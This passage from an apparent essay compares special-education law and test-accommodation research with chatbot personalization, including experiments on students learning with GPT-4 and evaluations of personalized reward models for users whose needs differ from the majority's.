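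The Eighth Circuit's *Osseo Area Schools, Independent School District No. 279 v. A.J.T* (2024) describes how the district's explanation kept changing. First, officials said state law didn't require evening teaching. The next year, they wanted to avoid setting an unfavorable precedent for themselves and other districts. Later they said teaching A.J.T. at home would be too restrictive and that they needed data to support the change. Meanwhile, she got 4.25 hours of teaching a day, about 65% of what her peers got, according to the Council for Exceptional Children's *Supreme Court Affirms Rights of Student with Disabilities*. When she was about to enter a middle school that closed at 2:40 p.m., the district proposed cutting this to about three hours.

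An administrative judge found that the district had put its staff's regular working hours ahead of her needs, and two federal courts agreed. Her progress reports showed that she met none of her annual goals in 2016, 2017, 2018 or 2020, and the record contained no reports for 2019. She had also been learning to use the toilet, with a goal of succeeding half the time. The district dropped that goal in 2017 because her school day was too short. When it restored the goal a year later, it recorded her success as minimal.

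The district argued that even a little progress was remarkable for a child with her disability, and that the courts were in effect requiring it to maximize her potential, which *Rowley* doesn't require. The Eighth Circuit answered that the issue was whether an administrative choice had caused her lack of progress. Experts testified that she would have learned more with evening teaching, and none of the district's explanations concerned her individual needs. The district also argued that judges should assess a plan by what the school knew when writing it. The court accepted this principle, but each year of missed goals had given the district more reason to expect that the same hours would fail again.

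The remedy was 495 hours of extra teaching, plus regular instruction at home from 4:30 to 6 p.m. The ordinary school day suits almost every child. A.J.T. may have been the only student in her district who needed a different one, but she was still entitled to it. If families in the district had voted on the timetable, hers would have lost, much as the low-income students lose in the Pell Grant example.

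Her family also sued under two broader laws against disability discrimination, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. The lower courts ruled against the family because those courts required proof, in education cases, that a school had acted with "bad faith or gross misjudgment." According to SCOTUSblog's *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools, Independent School District No. 279* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement in June 2025. Students now have to meet only the same standards as other people who bring disability discrimination claims.

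Under those standards, a person generally has to prove intentional discrimination to get compensation but not to get a court-ordered change, according to a legal update from the Iowa Legislature. Compensation matters because courts generally don't award damages under IDEA, as Marsico notes. The ruling was still narrow, as Roberts acknowledged in a passage that Education Week quotes. The Court didn't decide whether Osseo had discriminated against A.J.T., and it sent that claim back to the lower courts.

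### Who wins and who can afford to sue

It is hard to tell whether *Endrew F.* has helped families win more often. Marsico argues that the decision raised the standard in most federal appeals courts and leaves room for a future right to equal opportunity. Zirkel, writing shortly after the decision, was more doubtful. He reported that advocates were calling it a dramatic improvement, while some school districts' lawyers said that other courts had already been stricter. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education told its schools in 2017 not to expect a major shift, because the federal appeals court for the state already required a meaningful benefit.

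These views are compatible, since the new standard would change most in places where the old one was lowest. But they concern what courts say a school must do, and a higher standard needn't lead to more wins for families. A district that expects to lose under the new standard has a reason to settle or write a better plan. The disputes that still reach a judge may then be as close as before. Families may win about as often even if many more children are getting suitable plans, and a count of court decisions would miss that improvement.

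Families have both won and lost individual cases. Zachary's old district lost again in *L.H. et al v. Hamilton County Department of Education*, in U.S. District Court. The family won at trial in August 2017, then won repayment of private school costs on appeal, and the district had to pay their legal fees. In *Minnetonka Public Schools v. M.L.K.* (2022), a family won before an administrative judge and a federal judge but lost on appeal to the Eighth Circuit.

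The evidence on the burden of litigation is clearer, although it also comes from individual cases. The Deals asked for a hearing in September 1999. The hearing included 27 days of testimony from 20 witnesses, and the judge reviewed tens of thousands of pages of exhibits. The district then brought in four new expert witnesses for the trial court. The final appeal ended in 2008, when Zachary was about fourteen. The courts reduced the family's claims for both legal fees and the cost of ABA.

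Families who win can usually recover their lawyers' fees, but until then they have to pay as they go or find a lawyer who will wait for the money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that they can't recover what they spend on expert witnesses. Walsh (2008), in *Parents Who Won Supreme Court Case on Special Education Lose in Appeals*, describes the case of Jeff and Sandee Winkelman, an Ohio couple whose son has a form of autism. They had a lawyer at trial and lost. By the time they appealed, they couldn't afford one, and the appeals court wouldn't let them represent their son themselves. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that parents could bring such cases without a lawyer, but the Winkelmans lost their appeal a year later.

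The remedies also favor families with money. Endrew's parents and the Deals paid for private services first and asked for repayment afterward. A family that can't pay up front has nothing to claim back, however bad the school's plan was. Courts can order extra teaching instead, as they did for A.J.T., but only after the child has lost learning time.

Because of this inequality, a district that changes its services mainly in response to legal challenges will hear most from parents with money, time and confidence. A chatbot company that relied on complaints from disabled users would likewise tend to hear from those who knew what a better answer looked like and found the complaint form easy to use.

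### Six tests for a claim of individualization

The statute and these cases together provide six tests a school must pass before it can fairly claim to have individualized a child's education. For each test, the table gives an example of the problem from the cases and a rough equivalent for a chatbot.

| Test | What went wrong in a school | What a chatbot would need |
|---|---|---|
| Individual assessment | Osseo set A.J.T.'s hours by the staff's working day | Information about what this user can do and what gets in the way, beyond the name of a disability |
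| No predetermined method | Hamilton County had ruled out intensive ABA before it met the Deals | The ability to change the kind of help, including its form |
| A measurable and ambitious goal | Douglas County largely repeated Endrew's old goals | A stated result, such as explaining the moon's phases the next day |
| Monitored progress | The record had no progress reports on A.J.T. for 2019 | A check on whether the user reached the goal, separate from whether the user liked the answer |
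| Revision | Douglas County kept much the same approach to Endrew's behavior after Firefly's had worked | A different approach when the first one fails |
| A right to contest | The Deals could speak at meetings but couldn't affect the services | Someone independent who can order a change |

Custom instructions and stored memory can partly meet the first two tests, but neither sets a goal or measures progress. The comparisons in preference training don't do so either, and an annotator usually judges an answer before anyone could know whether it helped. In a school, a teacher could set the goal and measure progress, and the chatbot would then be one service within a larger plan.

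An independent right to contest is the hardest protection to reproduce. Users can switch chatbots, whereas children in public schools often can't change schools. But switching doesn't help if every product has the same weakness, or if the user doesn't realize that a better answer was possible.

Schools can satisfy some of these tests with very little effort. If the goal for the student with dyslexia were 71 words a minute, the school could measure it precisely, report on it monthly and announce success at the end of the year. *Endrew F.* requires ambitious goals to prevent this, but somebody still has to judge how much progress is realistic. That judgment depends partly on how well the available teaching methods and accommodations work. A team can assess a child carefully, listen to the parents and review the plan every year, and still choose support that makes no difference.

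## Experiments on test accommodations

An accommodation is a change to teaching or testing that removes a barrier without changing what the student has to learn or show. Common examples are extra time, Braille and having someone read the questions aloud. Researchers can check whether an accommodation meets a need by comparing test scores with and without it. Their experiments show that students and teachers often approve of accommodations that don't raise scores.

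### Comparing the gains of two groups

Suppose a school tries reading the questions aloud on a science test and gets these average scores:

| Group | Standard test | Questions read aloud | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with dyslexia | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Other students | 75 | 79 | 4 |

The 12-point gain alone doesn't show that reading aloud removed a barrier, because it might make the test easier for anyone. Researchers therefore also test students without the disability and subtract their gain:

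$$(62-50)-(79-75)=8$$

*The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, by Sireci, Li and Scarpati, describes the traditional standard, called the interaction hypothesis. An accommodation should raise the scores of students who need it and leave other students' scores unchanged. For a blind student, a printed math test is partly a test of sight. Braille removes that obstacle without helping sighted students. If an accommodation would raise everyone's scores, the students who get it may have an unfair advantage.

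Reading the questions aloud fails this standard in the example, because the other students gained 4 points. A weaker standard, called differential boost, requires only that students with disabilities gain more than other students. The example meets it, because students with disabilities gained 12 points.

Differential boost seems more realistic for a condition like dyslexia. Reading ability varies by degree, so some students without a diagnosis also read slowly and would probably gain a little from hearing the questions. But this weaker standard can still be unfair. If only diagnosed students get the accommodation, a slow reader who just misses the cutoff goes without help that would have raised their score.

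Sireci and colleagues found 38 studies with data on accommodations for disabled students or English learners, and 21 of these assigned the testing conditions at random. The accommodations, students and results all varied widely. The studies showed fairly consistently that extra time helped students with disabilities more than it helped others, which was partly why the reviewers proposed revising the interaction hypothesis.

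Either standard can mislead if students without disabilities already score close to the maximum. If they average 97 out of 100, they can gain only 3 points, so an accommodation that would help everyone equally on a harder test will seem to help only students with disabilities.

### The Texas reading test

A 2006 experiment in Texas produced the pattern that the interaction hypothesis predicts. The participants were third graders, some with dyslexia and trouble decoding (working out words from their letters) and others with average decoding skills. They all took the same version of the state's reading test, but were randomly assigned to take it either in the usual way or with a package of accommodations.

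The package split the test into two sessions and had the proper nouns and question stems read aloud to students. Students read the passages themselves, so the test still measured reading comprehension. Reading the proper nouns aloud was a clever choice because a child can often guess an ordinary word from the sentence around it, but not an unfamiliar name, and decoding that name has little to do with understanding the story.

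Only the students with decoding problems benefited. Their average score rose significantly, and their odds of passing rose sevenfold. Odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so the pass rate itself rose by less than sevenfold. For example, if 10% would pass the standard test, the odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by seven gives 7 to 9, or a pass rate of 44%. A rise of that size can come from a modest improvement in scores if many students start just below the pass mark, but passing may still matter a great deal to the student.

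The experiment is strong evidence because assignment was random and the researchers chose the accommodations for a specific, measured difficulty. It doesn't show which part of the package helped, since students received the extra session and the reading aloud together. It also covers only one grade, one test and one kind of disability, and most school accommodations are much less closely matched to the difficulty they are supposed to address.

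### Mixed results for extra time and reading aloud

Across many experiments, the typical benefit is smaller and less confined to students with disabilities. *A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Vanchu-Orosco, 2012) combined 119 results from 34 studies. Accommodations raised the scores of students with disabilities by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. They raised other students' scores by 0.17, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Both gains were statistically significant, so the averages fit differential boost, in which students with disabilities gain more, but not the strict interaction hypothesis, in which only they gain.

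Changes to timing or scheduling helped students with disabilities more (0.47) than changes to how the test presented its material (0.22), such as reading it aloud. For students with learning disabilities, presentation changes had a larger effect (0.36). Vanchu-Orosco also examined why results differed between studies. Test characteristics accounted for 35% of the variation, student characteristics for 22%, and the accommodation for only 7%. These percentages come from separate analyses and can overlap. Asking whether extra time works may therefore be less useful than asking who would get it and on what test.

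NCEO's *Extended Time* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Center on Educational Outcomes at the University of Minnesota, lists 26 studies of this accommodation, which usually gives students one and a half to two times the standard limit. Eleven studies found a benefit, three had mixed results, and twelve found no significant effect. This tally is consistent with the average of 0.47, because small studies can easily miss a real effect. But it means a school can't assume extra time will help a particular student.

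Extra time helps only students who run out of time on questions they could answer. NCEO describes a study of the SAT in which students of medium and high ability benefited from extra time, especially in math, while students of low ability gained little or nothing. Digital Promise's *Making Extended Time Work for All Students* describes four ways eighth graders with learning disabilities used their time on a federal math test. One group hurried through, often guessing or skipping questions, so a longer limit would offer them little.

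That test was the 2017 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a representative sample of students. It was digital, so researchers could see how long each student spent and which tools they opened. Students normally had 30 minutes for a block of questions, and those with extended time had up to 90. Researchers at Teachers College, Columbia University found that only about 28% of the students with disabilities who had extended time used any of it. Those who thought the test was unimportant were less likely to use the extra time.

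Ogut, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Universal by Design* that students who used their extra time were 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points more likely to answer a question correctly than students who had extra time but didn't use it. The comparison adjusts for family background, school and question difficulty, but can't fully adjust for motivation. Students who use extra time are probably trying harder, and might have done better under any time limit.

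*Extended Time Accommodation and the Academic, Behavioral, and Psychological Outcomes of Students* (2023), another analysis of the same test, shows how misleading such comparisons can be. It compares both groups with students who had learning disabilities but no extended time. Students who used their extra time scored higher than this third group, and students who had it but didn't use it scored lower. Being allowed extra time is unlikely to have lowered anyone's score, so the groups must have differed in other ways.

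The same caution applies to Digital Promise's *Rethinking Testing Accommodations to Effectively Support Learners* (2025), which reports on more than 2,700 eighth graders with disabilities who took the NAEP test. Students with extended time alone outscored those with both extended time and breaks, and those with breaks alone had the lowest scores. Students with both accommodations spent more time on the questions and used more of the digital tools than those with only breaks, but this didn't lead to higher scores.

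Breaks may interrupt students' concentration, as Digital Promise suggests, but students with emotional or behavioral needs were more likely to get breaks, while students with learning disabilities tended to get extended time, so the two groups' scores might have differed without any accommodations. The study supports Digital Promise's advice not to assume that more accommodations are better, but only an experiment could show that adding breaks makes a student do worse.

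Whether reading a test aloud is a valid accommodation depends on the test's purpose. It removes an irrelevant barrier on a math test, but on a decoding test it would do the student's task for them. Sireci and colleagues cite an earlier review in which reading math tests aloud seemed to help students with disabilities and not others. The results for reading tests are less encouraging. In a small 2024 experiment, seven third and fourth graders who decoded poorly took a comprehension test under several conditions. None improved significantly when they only heard the text, but two did when they also got help with vocabulary.

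That experiment is one of 13 studies published in 2024 that are covered in NCEO's *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations*. Ten examined what people thought of accommodations, and only six compared effects on scores. Eight had fewer than 50 participants. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers had most often studied effects on scores, so the focus has shifted away from whether accommodations work and toward whether people like them. Most of the 2024 studies also concerned extended time and learning disabilities, so there is little evidence of any kind for students with rarer disabilities.

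### Supports that help everyone

If an accommodation helps nearly every student, a school could give it to all of them. Suppose that doubling the time limit on a history test raised everyone's score by 10 points. Under the interaction hypothesis, that equal gain would make extra time an invalid accommodation for disabled students. But it would also suggest that the test was measuring speed, which few history teachers care about. Unless speed is part of the skill being tested, it would make sense to relax the limit for everyone.

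This is the reasoning behind universal design, which means making a test accessible to as many students as possible from the start instead of adjusting it afterward. Ogut and colleagues trace its use in testing to principles published in 2002, before most tests were digital. Designers should define exactly what a test measures, write simple instructions, make the text easy to read, and try the test on a range of students, including those with disabilities.

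The NAEP test offered some tools to everyone, including on-screen scratch paper and text-to-speech, which reads questions aloud. The tools had mixed results. Students with disabilities who used text-to-speech did about as well overall as those who didn't. Students without disabilities did about one percentage point worse on questions where they used it. Ogut and colleagues suggest it may have distracted them, but students may also have turned it on when they were already struggling.

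The on-screen equation editor shows why this alternative explanation matters. Students who used it were between about 15 and 34 percentage points less likely to answer correctly, depending on the group and the method of analysis. That gap seems too large for distraction alone to explain. The editor was available only on certain questions that required a typed answer. The analysis adjusted for each question's difficulty and wording but, judging by the listed variables, not for its format. Students probably did worse on those questions for reasons other than the editor.

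Developers could apply universal design to chatbots by giving every user buttons for shorter sentences, audio and image descriptions. Users wouldn't have to disclose a disability, write an instruction or already know that these options existed. This would address one difficulty in the college-aid example, where the people who most needed a different answer were the least likely to ask for it. It would also avoid conflict between the needs of the majority and the minority, since a button barely affects people who don't use it.

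However, a standard set of options can meet only the needs that its designers thought of. A tool may also go unused, like most of the extra time on the NAEP test, if users don't know how it would help them. And some needs are too unusual for any general design. Osseo's schools could have improved every classroom in the district without helping A.J.T., who couldn't attend in the morning.

### Liking a support and benefiting from it

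*The Effects of Testing Accommodations on Students' Performances and Reactions to Testing* (2008) tested how well students' opinions would work as a way to choose among accommodations. In the study, 170 fourth and eighth graders, with and without disabilities, took equivalent math and reading tests with and without accommodations, then answered questions about the experience. The accommodations generally raised scores, and in reading they helped students with disabilities more. Most students liked the accommodations, but how a student felt about them had no significant relationship with how much that student gained.

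The two could still be related. In a sample of 170, a simple correlation of 0.25 or higher would probably be significant, but a weaker one could go undetected. Most students were also positive, so their opinions varied little, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, students' opinions would have given a school little help in deciding who should keep an accommodation.

A very small study in NCEO's latest review shows the same divergence. Ten middle school students with learning disabilities in math took a test in an ordinary setting and in a more comfortable one, with better lighting and a familiar adult in charge. Eight were less anxious in the comfortable room, but only five scored higher. Similarly, students with extended time on the NAEP test reported less time pressure whether or not they used the extra time.

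Lower anxiety is a real benefit, and for some students it may be reason enough to provide the room. A student's own report is the best evidence of lower anxiety, but it isn't evidence about scores or learning.

Teachers' judgment also has limits, although they know more about testing than their students do. In two studies published in 2000, Lynn Fuchs and colleagues gave students short tests with and without each accommodation and compared each student's gain with the usual gain among students without disabilities. Teachers recommended accommodations for many students who gained no more from them than students without disabilities did. The short tests were better than teachers at identifying the students who would gain more.

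The teachers' generosity is understandable, because an unnecessary accommodation seems harmless and denying a necessary one is clearly unfair. Habit may also matter. Digital Promise suggests it as a reason for the tendency to give extended time for one kind of disability and breaks for another. A developer who asked special education teachers to compare a chatbot's answers would get better-informed judgments than the general public would give, but they would still be opinions about what helps.

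The same gap between opinion and benefit appears in research on learning styles, the popular idea that people learn best when teaching matches their preferred style, such as visual or verbal. In *Learning Styles* (2008), Harold Pashler and colleagues accepted that people have preferences about how they receive information, and reviewed the evidence on whether matching teaching to those preferences improves learning.

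To show that matching teaching to learning style helps, researchers have to sort students by style, randomly assign them to different teaching methods and give them all the same test. The best method must then differ between the groups. If visual learners score 70 with diagrams and 60 with a lecture, verbal learners must do better with the lecture. If verbal learners score 65 with diagrams and 60 with the lecture, diagrams are better for everyone, even though visual learners gain more. That larger gain would meet the differential boost criterion, which is meant to justify giving a support to one group. Matching by style requires stronger evidence because it would give the two groups different teaching.

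Pashler and colleagues found very few suitably designed experiments on matching teaching to learning styles, and several of those contradicted the idea. They concluded that schools had no adequate basis for the practice. Some students still need different materials. A blind student needs audio or Braille because print is inaccessible, whatever style the student prefers. The finding is a reason not to infer a need from a stated preference, even a sincere and consistent one.

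### Measuring one student's progress

Group experiments can establish that an accommodation works on average, but an IEP team has to decide about one child. The team could test that child repeatedly with and without the support, as Fuchs and colleagues did in brief form. The difficulty is that anyone's scores go up and down. Suppose the student with dyslexia takes a series of short science quizzes, half of them with the text read aloud, and the student's scores typically vary by 10 points for unrelated reasons. With eight quizzes in each format, the standard error of the difference is

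$$10\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{8}}=5$$

A true benefit of 10 points would be twice the standard error, so it could be distinguished from chance about half the time. Reaching that precision takes sixteen quizzes, whereas asking the student which version they prefer takes a few seconds. This difference in time helps explain why schools and technology companies rely so heavily on opinions.

Special educators have a more practical method called data-based individualization. A teacher sets a goal, starts with a program that has worked for similar students, and gives a short test every week or so. If several scores in a row fall below the line that leads to the goal, the teacher changes the program and keeps testing. The law requires schools to monitor progress, but this method also includes a rule for when to change the program.

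In a 2018 meta-analysis, Pyung-Gang Jung and colleagues found that students with intensive learning needs did better on average when their teachers used this approach. Testing alone can't teach anyone to read, so the benefit presumably depends on teachers using the results to change their lessons when a student's progress stalls.

This approach doesn't require an accurate theory of the student at the start. A teacher who wrongly expects audio to help can find out within weeks.

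### Students who practiced with a chatbot

An experiment in a Turkish high school shows how far students' immediate success can diverge from their learning when a language model helps them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute math sessions in fall 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practiced on a set of problems and then took an exam without notes or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

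The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practice in one of three ways. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others could also use GPT Base, a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4. In GPT Tutor, the model was given the correct solution and common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints without revealing the full answer.

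The table starts from the average scores of students without AI and adds the estimated effect of each chatbot.

| Practice condition | Score during practice | Score on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no significant difference to exam scores.

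The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, investigates why. Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it that question ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered students' practice scores but had no significant effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If students had studied the faulty solutions, they would probably have repeated the errors on the exam, so they seem to have copied the answers, right or wrong, without learning much from them.

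Current models make far fewer mistakes in high school math, but that wouldn't prevent people from copying their answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave GPT-5 the correct solutions in advance and still found harm. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In each, some participants had the assistant in a sidebar for most of the problems, then lost it without warning for the last three problems.

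| Experiment | Correct without AI: assisted group | Correct without AI: control group | Skipped: assisted group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone who was weak at fractions could pass that check by using the AI. In the second experiment, which used an unassisted pretest instead, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 and the difference in skipped problems was not significant.

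How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly asked for answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups, although their pretest scores were similar.

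Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that people who copied answers had less practice. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. The harm also isn't inevitable. In a university field experiment, encouraging students to use a course chatbot didn't affect their midterm results, but teaching them to use it as a tutor raised final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations.

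Neither the Turkish experiment nor those of Liu and colleagues reports separate results for disabled people, for whom an assistant can be an accommodation. An accommodation removes a barrier but leaves the work to the student, which helps to distinguish good uses of a chatbot from bad ones. Reading a word problem aloud to a student with dyslexia fits this definition, but solving the problem does not, because the student no longer does the math. The same student might still reasonably want a full solution when checking finished homework.

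### What ratings would have recorded

Bastani and colleagues also asked students how they thought they had done. Students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam, but didn't believe they had done worse or learned less. Students who used GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better, although they scored about the same as students without AI.

A company that relied on these opinions would probably have ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, which the exam results support. But it would have had no sign that GPT Base left students worse off than a textbook did, and it would have believed that GPT Tutor was improving their exam results. Ratings may therefore be good enough for choosing between two versions of a product but misleading about whether either one helps.

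Preference training has a similar weakness, because people usually choose between answers before they can know the consequences. Liu and colleagues argue that chatbots give instant, complete answers because developers optimize them for short-term helpfulness. Their experiments don't test that explanation, because they didn't compare models with different training. Still, if people tend to prefer answers that save them effort, preference training will make those answers more common, even when the effort was the purpose of the exercise.

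A user's preference is a more reliable guide when the user can judge the result soon. A blind person who asks for the expiration date on a package knows immediately whether the answer is usable, though not always whether it is right. For tone, comfort and length, the user's preference is often most of what matters. Preference is least reliable for learning, because the benefit comes later and the easiest option may feel the most helpful.

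A system that learns from what users like therefore needs evidence beyond their ratings whenever the goal is more than satisfaction. Developers of a tutoring chatbot, for example, could give a random sample of users a short quiz the next day, without assistance. They could use the results to check whether highly rated answers also lead to learning, and correct the reward model where they don't. The sample would need enough disabled users to check this separately for them, since an answer that teaches most people well could fail someone who can't read it comfortably.

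Personalization wouldn't remove the need for such checks. A reward model fitted only to the student with dyslexia would keep the majority's preferences from overriding that student's. But if the student kept choosing six dense paragraphs about the moon over the short version, the model would learn to favor the dense paragraphs.

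## Personalized reward models tested on dissenting users

A personalized reward model predicts what one user would choose, rather than what annotators choose on average. MaxMin-RLHF fits a reward model to each cluster of annotators, but the other annotators in a cluster can still outweigh a person with a rare need. Fitting the model to the individual should avoid this, but one person can't make enough comparisons to train a reward model from scratch. Most methods therefore also train on other people's choices, which can bring the majority's preferences back in.

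### Three designs

The simplest design is a separate reward model for each user, trained only on that user's choices so that other people's can't outweigh them. But InstructGPT's developers collected rankings for about 33,000 requests to train one reward model, and no chatbot user will supply nearly that many.

A second design, variational preference learning, infers what kind of user it is dealing with from a few choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a program called an encoder, which takes a handful of one person's comparisons and returns a short list of numbers, $z$. This list is called a latent vector because nobody observes it directly. The reward model then scores each answer with $z$ as an extra input, so that

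$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A,z)-r(B,z))}}$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together, so the encoder learns to extract whatever helps predict a person's other choices. If someone has picked the shorter answer four times, $z$ might be close to the vectors of other people who like short answers. Like the clustering methods, this method needs only a record of which choices came from the same person. Distributional preference learning can detect that people disagree about an answer, and variational preference learning is also meant to predict how a given user will judge it.

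The encoder returns a range of plausible vectors, which narrows as the user makes more choices. A system can therefore pick the questions that would narrow the range fastest. Poddar and colleagues report that their models outperform earlier methods by 10% to 25%.

The training penalizes the encoder for moving far from a common starting distribution, which probably works against atypical users. When someone has made only a few choices, the penalty keeps the estimate of their preferences near that starting point. This is sensible for most people, but a person with unusual needs may have to provide more evidence than others before the predictions change.

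The third design describes everyone as a different mixture of the same ingredients. Developers learn a small set of shared reward functions, or components, and give each user a weight on each one:

$$r_u(A)=w_1r_1(A)+w_2r_2(A)+\dots+w_Kr_K(A)$$

Two methods of this kind are LoRe (low-rank reward modeling) and PReF. With eight components, adding a new user requires estimating eight numbers instead of training a whole reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a finding that ten comparisons per user are enough for PReF. Training doesn't label the components, and they may not correspond to anything a person would recognize, such as length or warmth.

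### A need that no mixture can express

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This rule can make an atypical user impossible to represent, however many comparisons that person makes.

Suppose answer A explains the moon's phases in six dense paragraphs and answer B uses short sentences. There are three components, which score A above B by 0.5, 1 and 2 points. For any user, the gap between A and B is

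$$0.5\,w_1+1\,w_2+2\,w_3$$

Since the weights are non-negative and add up to one, this is a weighted average of 0.5, 1 and 2, so it can't be less than 0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model therefore predicts that every user will choose B at most 38% of the time. A student who can manage only B, and would choose it 95% of the time, needs a gap of about −3. However many components there are, the model can't predict that a user prefers B if every component scores A above B. The rule also limits how strongly the model can predict that a user needs A, because nobody's gap can exceed 2, the largest gap in any component.

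*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights, as does Freedman. A weight of −6 on the first component and 0 on the others gives the student the required gap of −3. The researchers compared this approach with LoRe on 60 simulated users, many of whom had opposite preferences. With a single component, LoRe predicted 51% of choices correctly, about the same as guessing, while the version with negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two components, because one could be the reverse of the other.

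LoRe can therefore represent dissenters if its training data contain enough of them for a component to form around their preferences. Negative weights reduce this dependence, but they are crude. A component that rewards six dense paragraphs may also reward accuracy and completeness, since these often occur together in good answers. With a weight of −6, the reward model would then favor short sentences but also penalize correct ones. A component that separates readability from everything else would serve the student better, but the system can learn one only from the choices of people who care about readability.

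### How varied the users must be

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to state exactly how varied the users must be for the shared-component design to learn efficiently. Kang's condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in which changing the reward could change someone's best answer.

Suppose the true components are accuracy, length and how well an answer works with a screen reader, and everyone in the data puts zero weight on the third. Their choices would then provide no evidence about screen reader compatibility, so more comparisons from them would never correct a mistake the system had learned about it, but a few from screen reader users could.

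Kang measures loss by how much worse the system's top-ranked answer is than the user's true best answer. When the condition holds, a simple method that keeps refitting the model to all past choices keeps total loss below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When the condition fails, total loss grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions for every method in a broad class. Logarithmic growth has no limit, but it is slow, since each tenfold increase in interactions adds about the same amount.

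A sufficient check is to multiply each user's list of weights by itself to form a matrix, average these matrices, and see whether the average is zero in any direction. Each user counts in proportion to how often they appear. If screen reader users make up 1% of interactions and have a weight of 1 on that component, and everyone else has a weight of 0, the entry for that component is 0.01. This doesn't violate the condition, but the signal is a hundredth as strong as it would be if everyone shared the need. The limit on total loss could then be too high to be very useful.

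The theory also makes the convenient assumptions that the true rewards fit the weighted-sum form and that every request has one clearly best answer for each user. The claim that diversity is strictly necessary may be too strong, because the paper's theorem about learning from past choices gives a similar guarantee without listing diversity as a condition. The experiments are simulations. In the main one, ten users with ten hidden components interacted with the system for 400,000 rounds, and nearly all the errors came early.

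Even so, the argument suggests that recruiting different people matters more than collecting more choices from the same ones. It also shows a weakness in Freedman's plan to keep a system up to date by learning the components once and fitting only weights for people who join later. No weights can represent a newcomer whose need isn't in the original components. The plan also uses the personalized reward models as a jury that votes on a single answer for everybody, so a dissenter can be outvoted even if the system models them perfectly.

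### Eight methods and one minority user

Most papers on personalization report average accuracy across users, which says little about dissenters. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, also published results for individual users. They compared eight methods, including two without any personalization, on three datasets:

- P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.
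- Personal-LLM has eight simulated users, each of which is really an existing reward model whose scores determine the user's choices.
- Reddit TL;DR has choices between summaries of Reddit posts, from the five human annotators who had judged the most.

So only five of the 19 users were people. The researchers took a majority vote on each comparison and called a user a minority user if the vote matched that user's choices less than 50% of the time. Only the eighth user in Personal-LLM qualified, with a match rate of 33%.

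This definition covers only people who disagree with the majority about most things. It would exclude a blind user who agreed with everyone else about accuracy and tone but differed on how to describe images.

All the methods that needed a language model used Llama-2-7B, which dates from 2023. Two of the designs described above were in the comparison, but the shared-component design was not. The other methods were:

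- a pretrained reward model with no further training on these users
- a pooled reward model, trained on everyone's choices together
- a pooled model that receives a label identifying the user
- a model that learns a vector for each known user and trains on both individual and shared preferences, which the researchers call Personalized RM
- group preference optimization (GPO), which trains a small extra network to predict choices from a few examples
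- retrieval, which gives a language model the user's three most relevant past choices and asks it to predict the next one

The table shows how often each method predicted choices correctly on Personal-LLM.

| Method | Average for the other seven users | Minority user |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 65% | 40% |
| Pooled reward model | 77% | 35% |
| Pooled model with user label | 79% | 36% |
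| Separate model per user | 82% | 71% |
| Variational preference learning | 77% | 35% |
| Personalized RM | 88% | 57% |
| GPO | 71% | 81% |
| Retrieval | 47% | 60% |

The pooled model was wrong about the minority user 65% of the time, so reversing its predictions would have made them right 65% of the time. Only GPO and the separate models were more accurate than that. A developer choosing by average accuracy would have picked Personalized RM, which had the highest average across all eight users but was right about the minority user 57% of the time.

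Variational preference learning matched the pooled model to two decimal places for all eight users, so its latent vector apparently made no difference in this test, although it did beat the pooled model on P-SOUPS. Retrieval scored 60% for the minority user, but that isn't impressive either, because it did slightly worse than guessing for the others.

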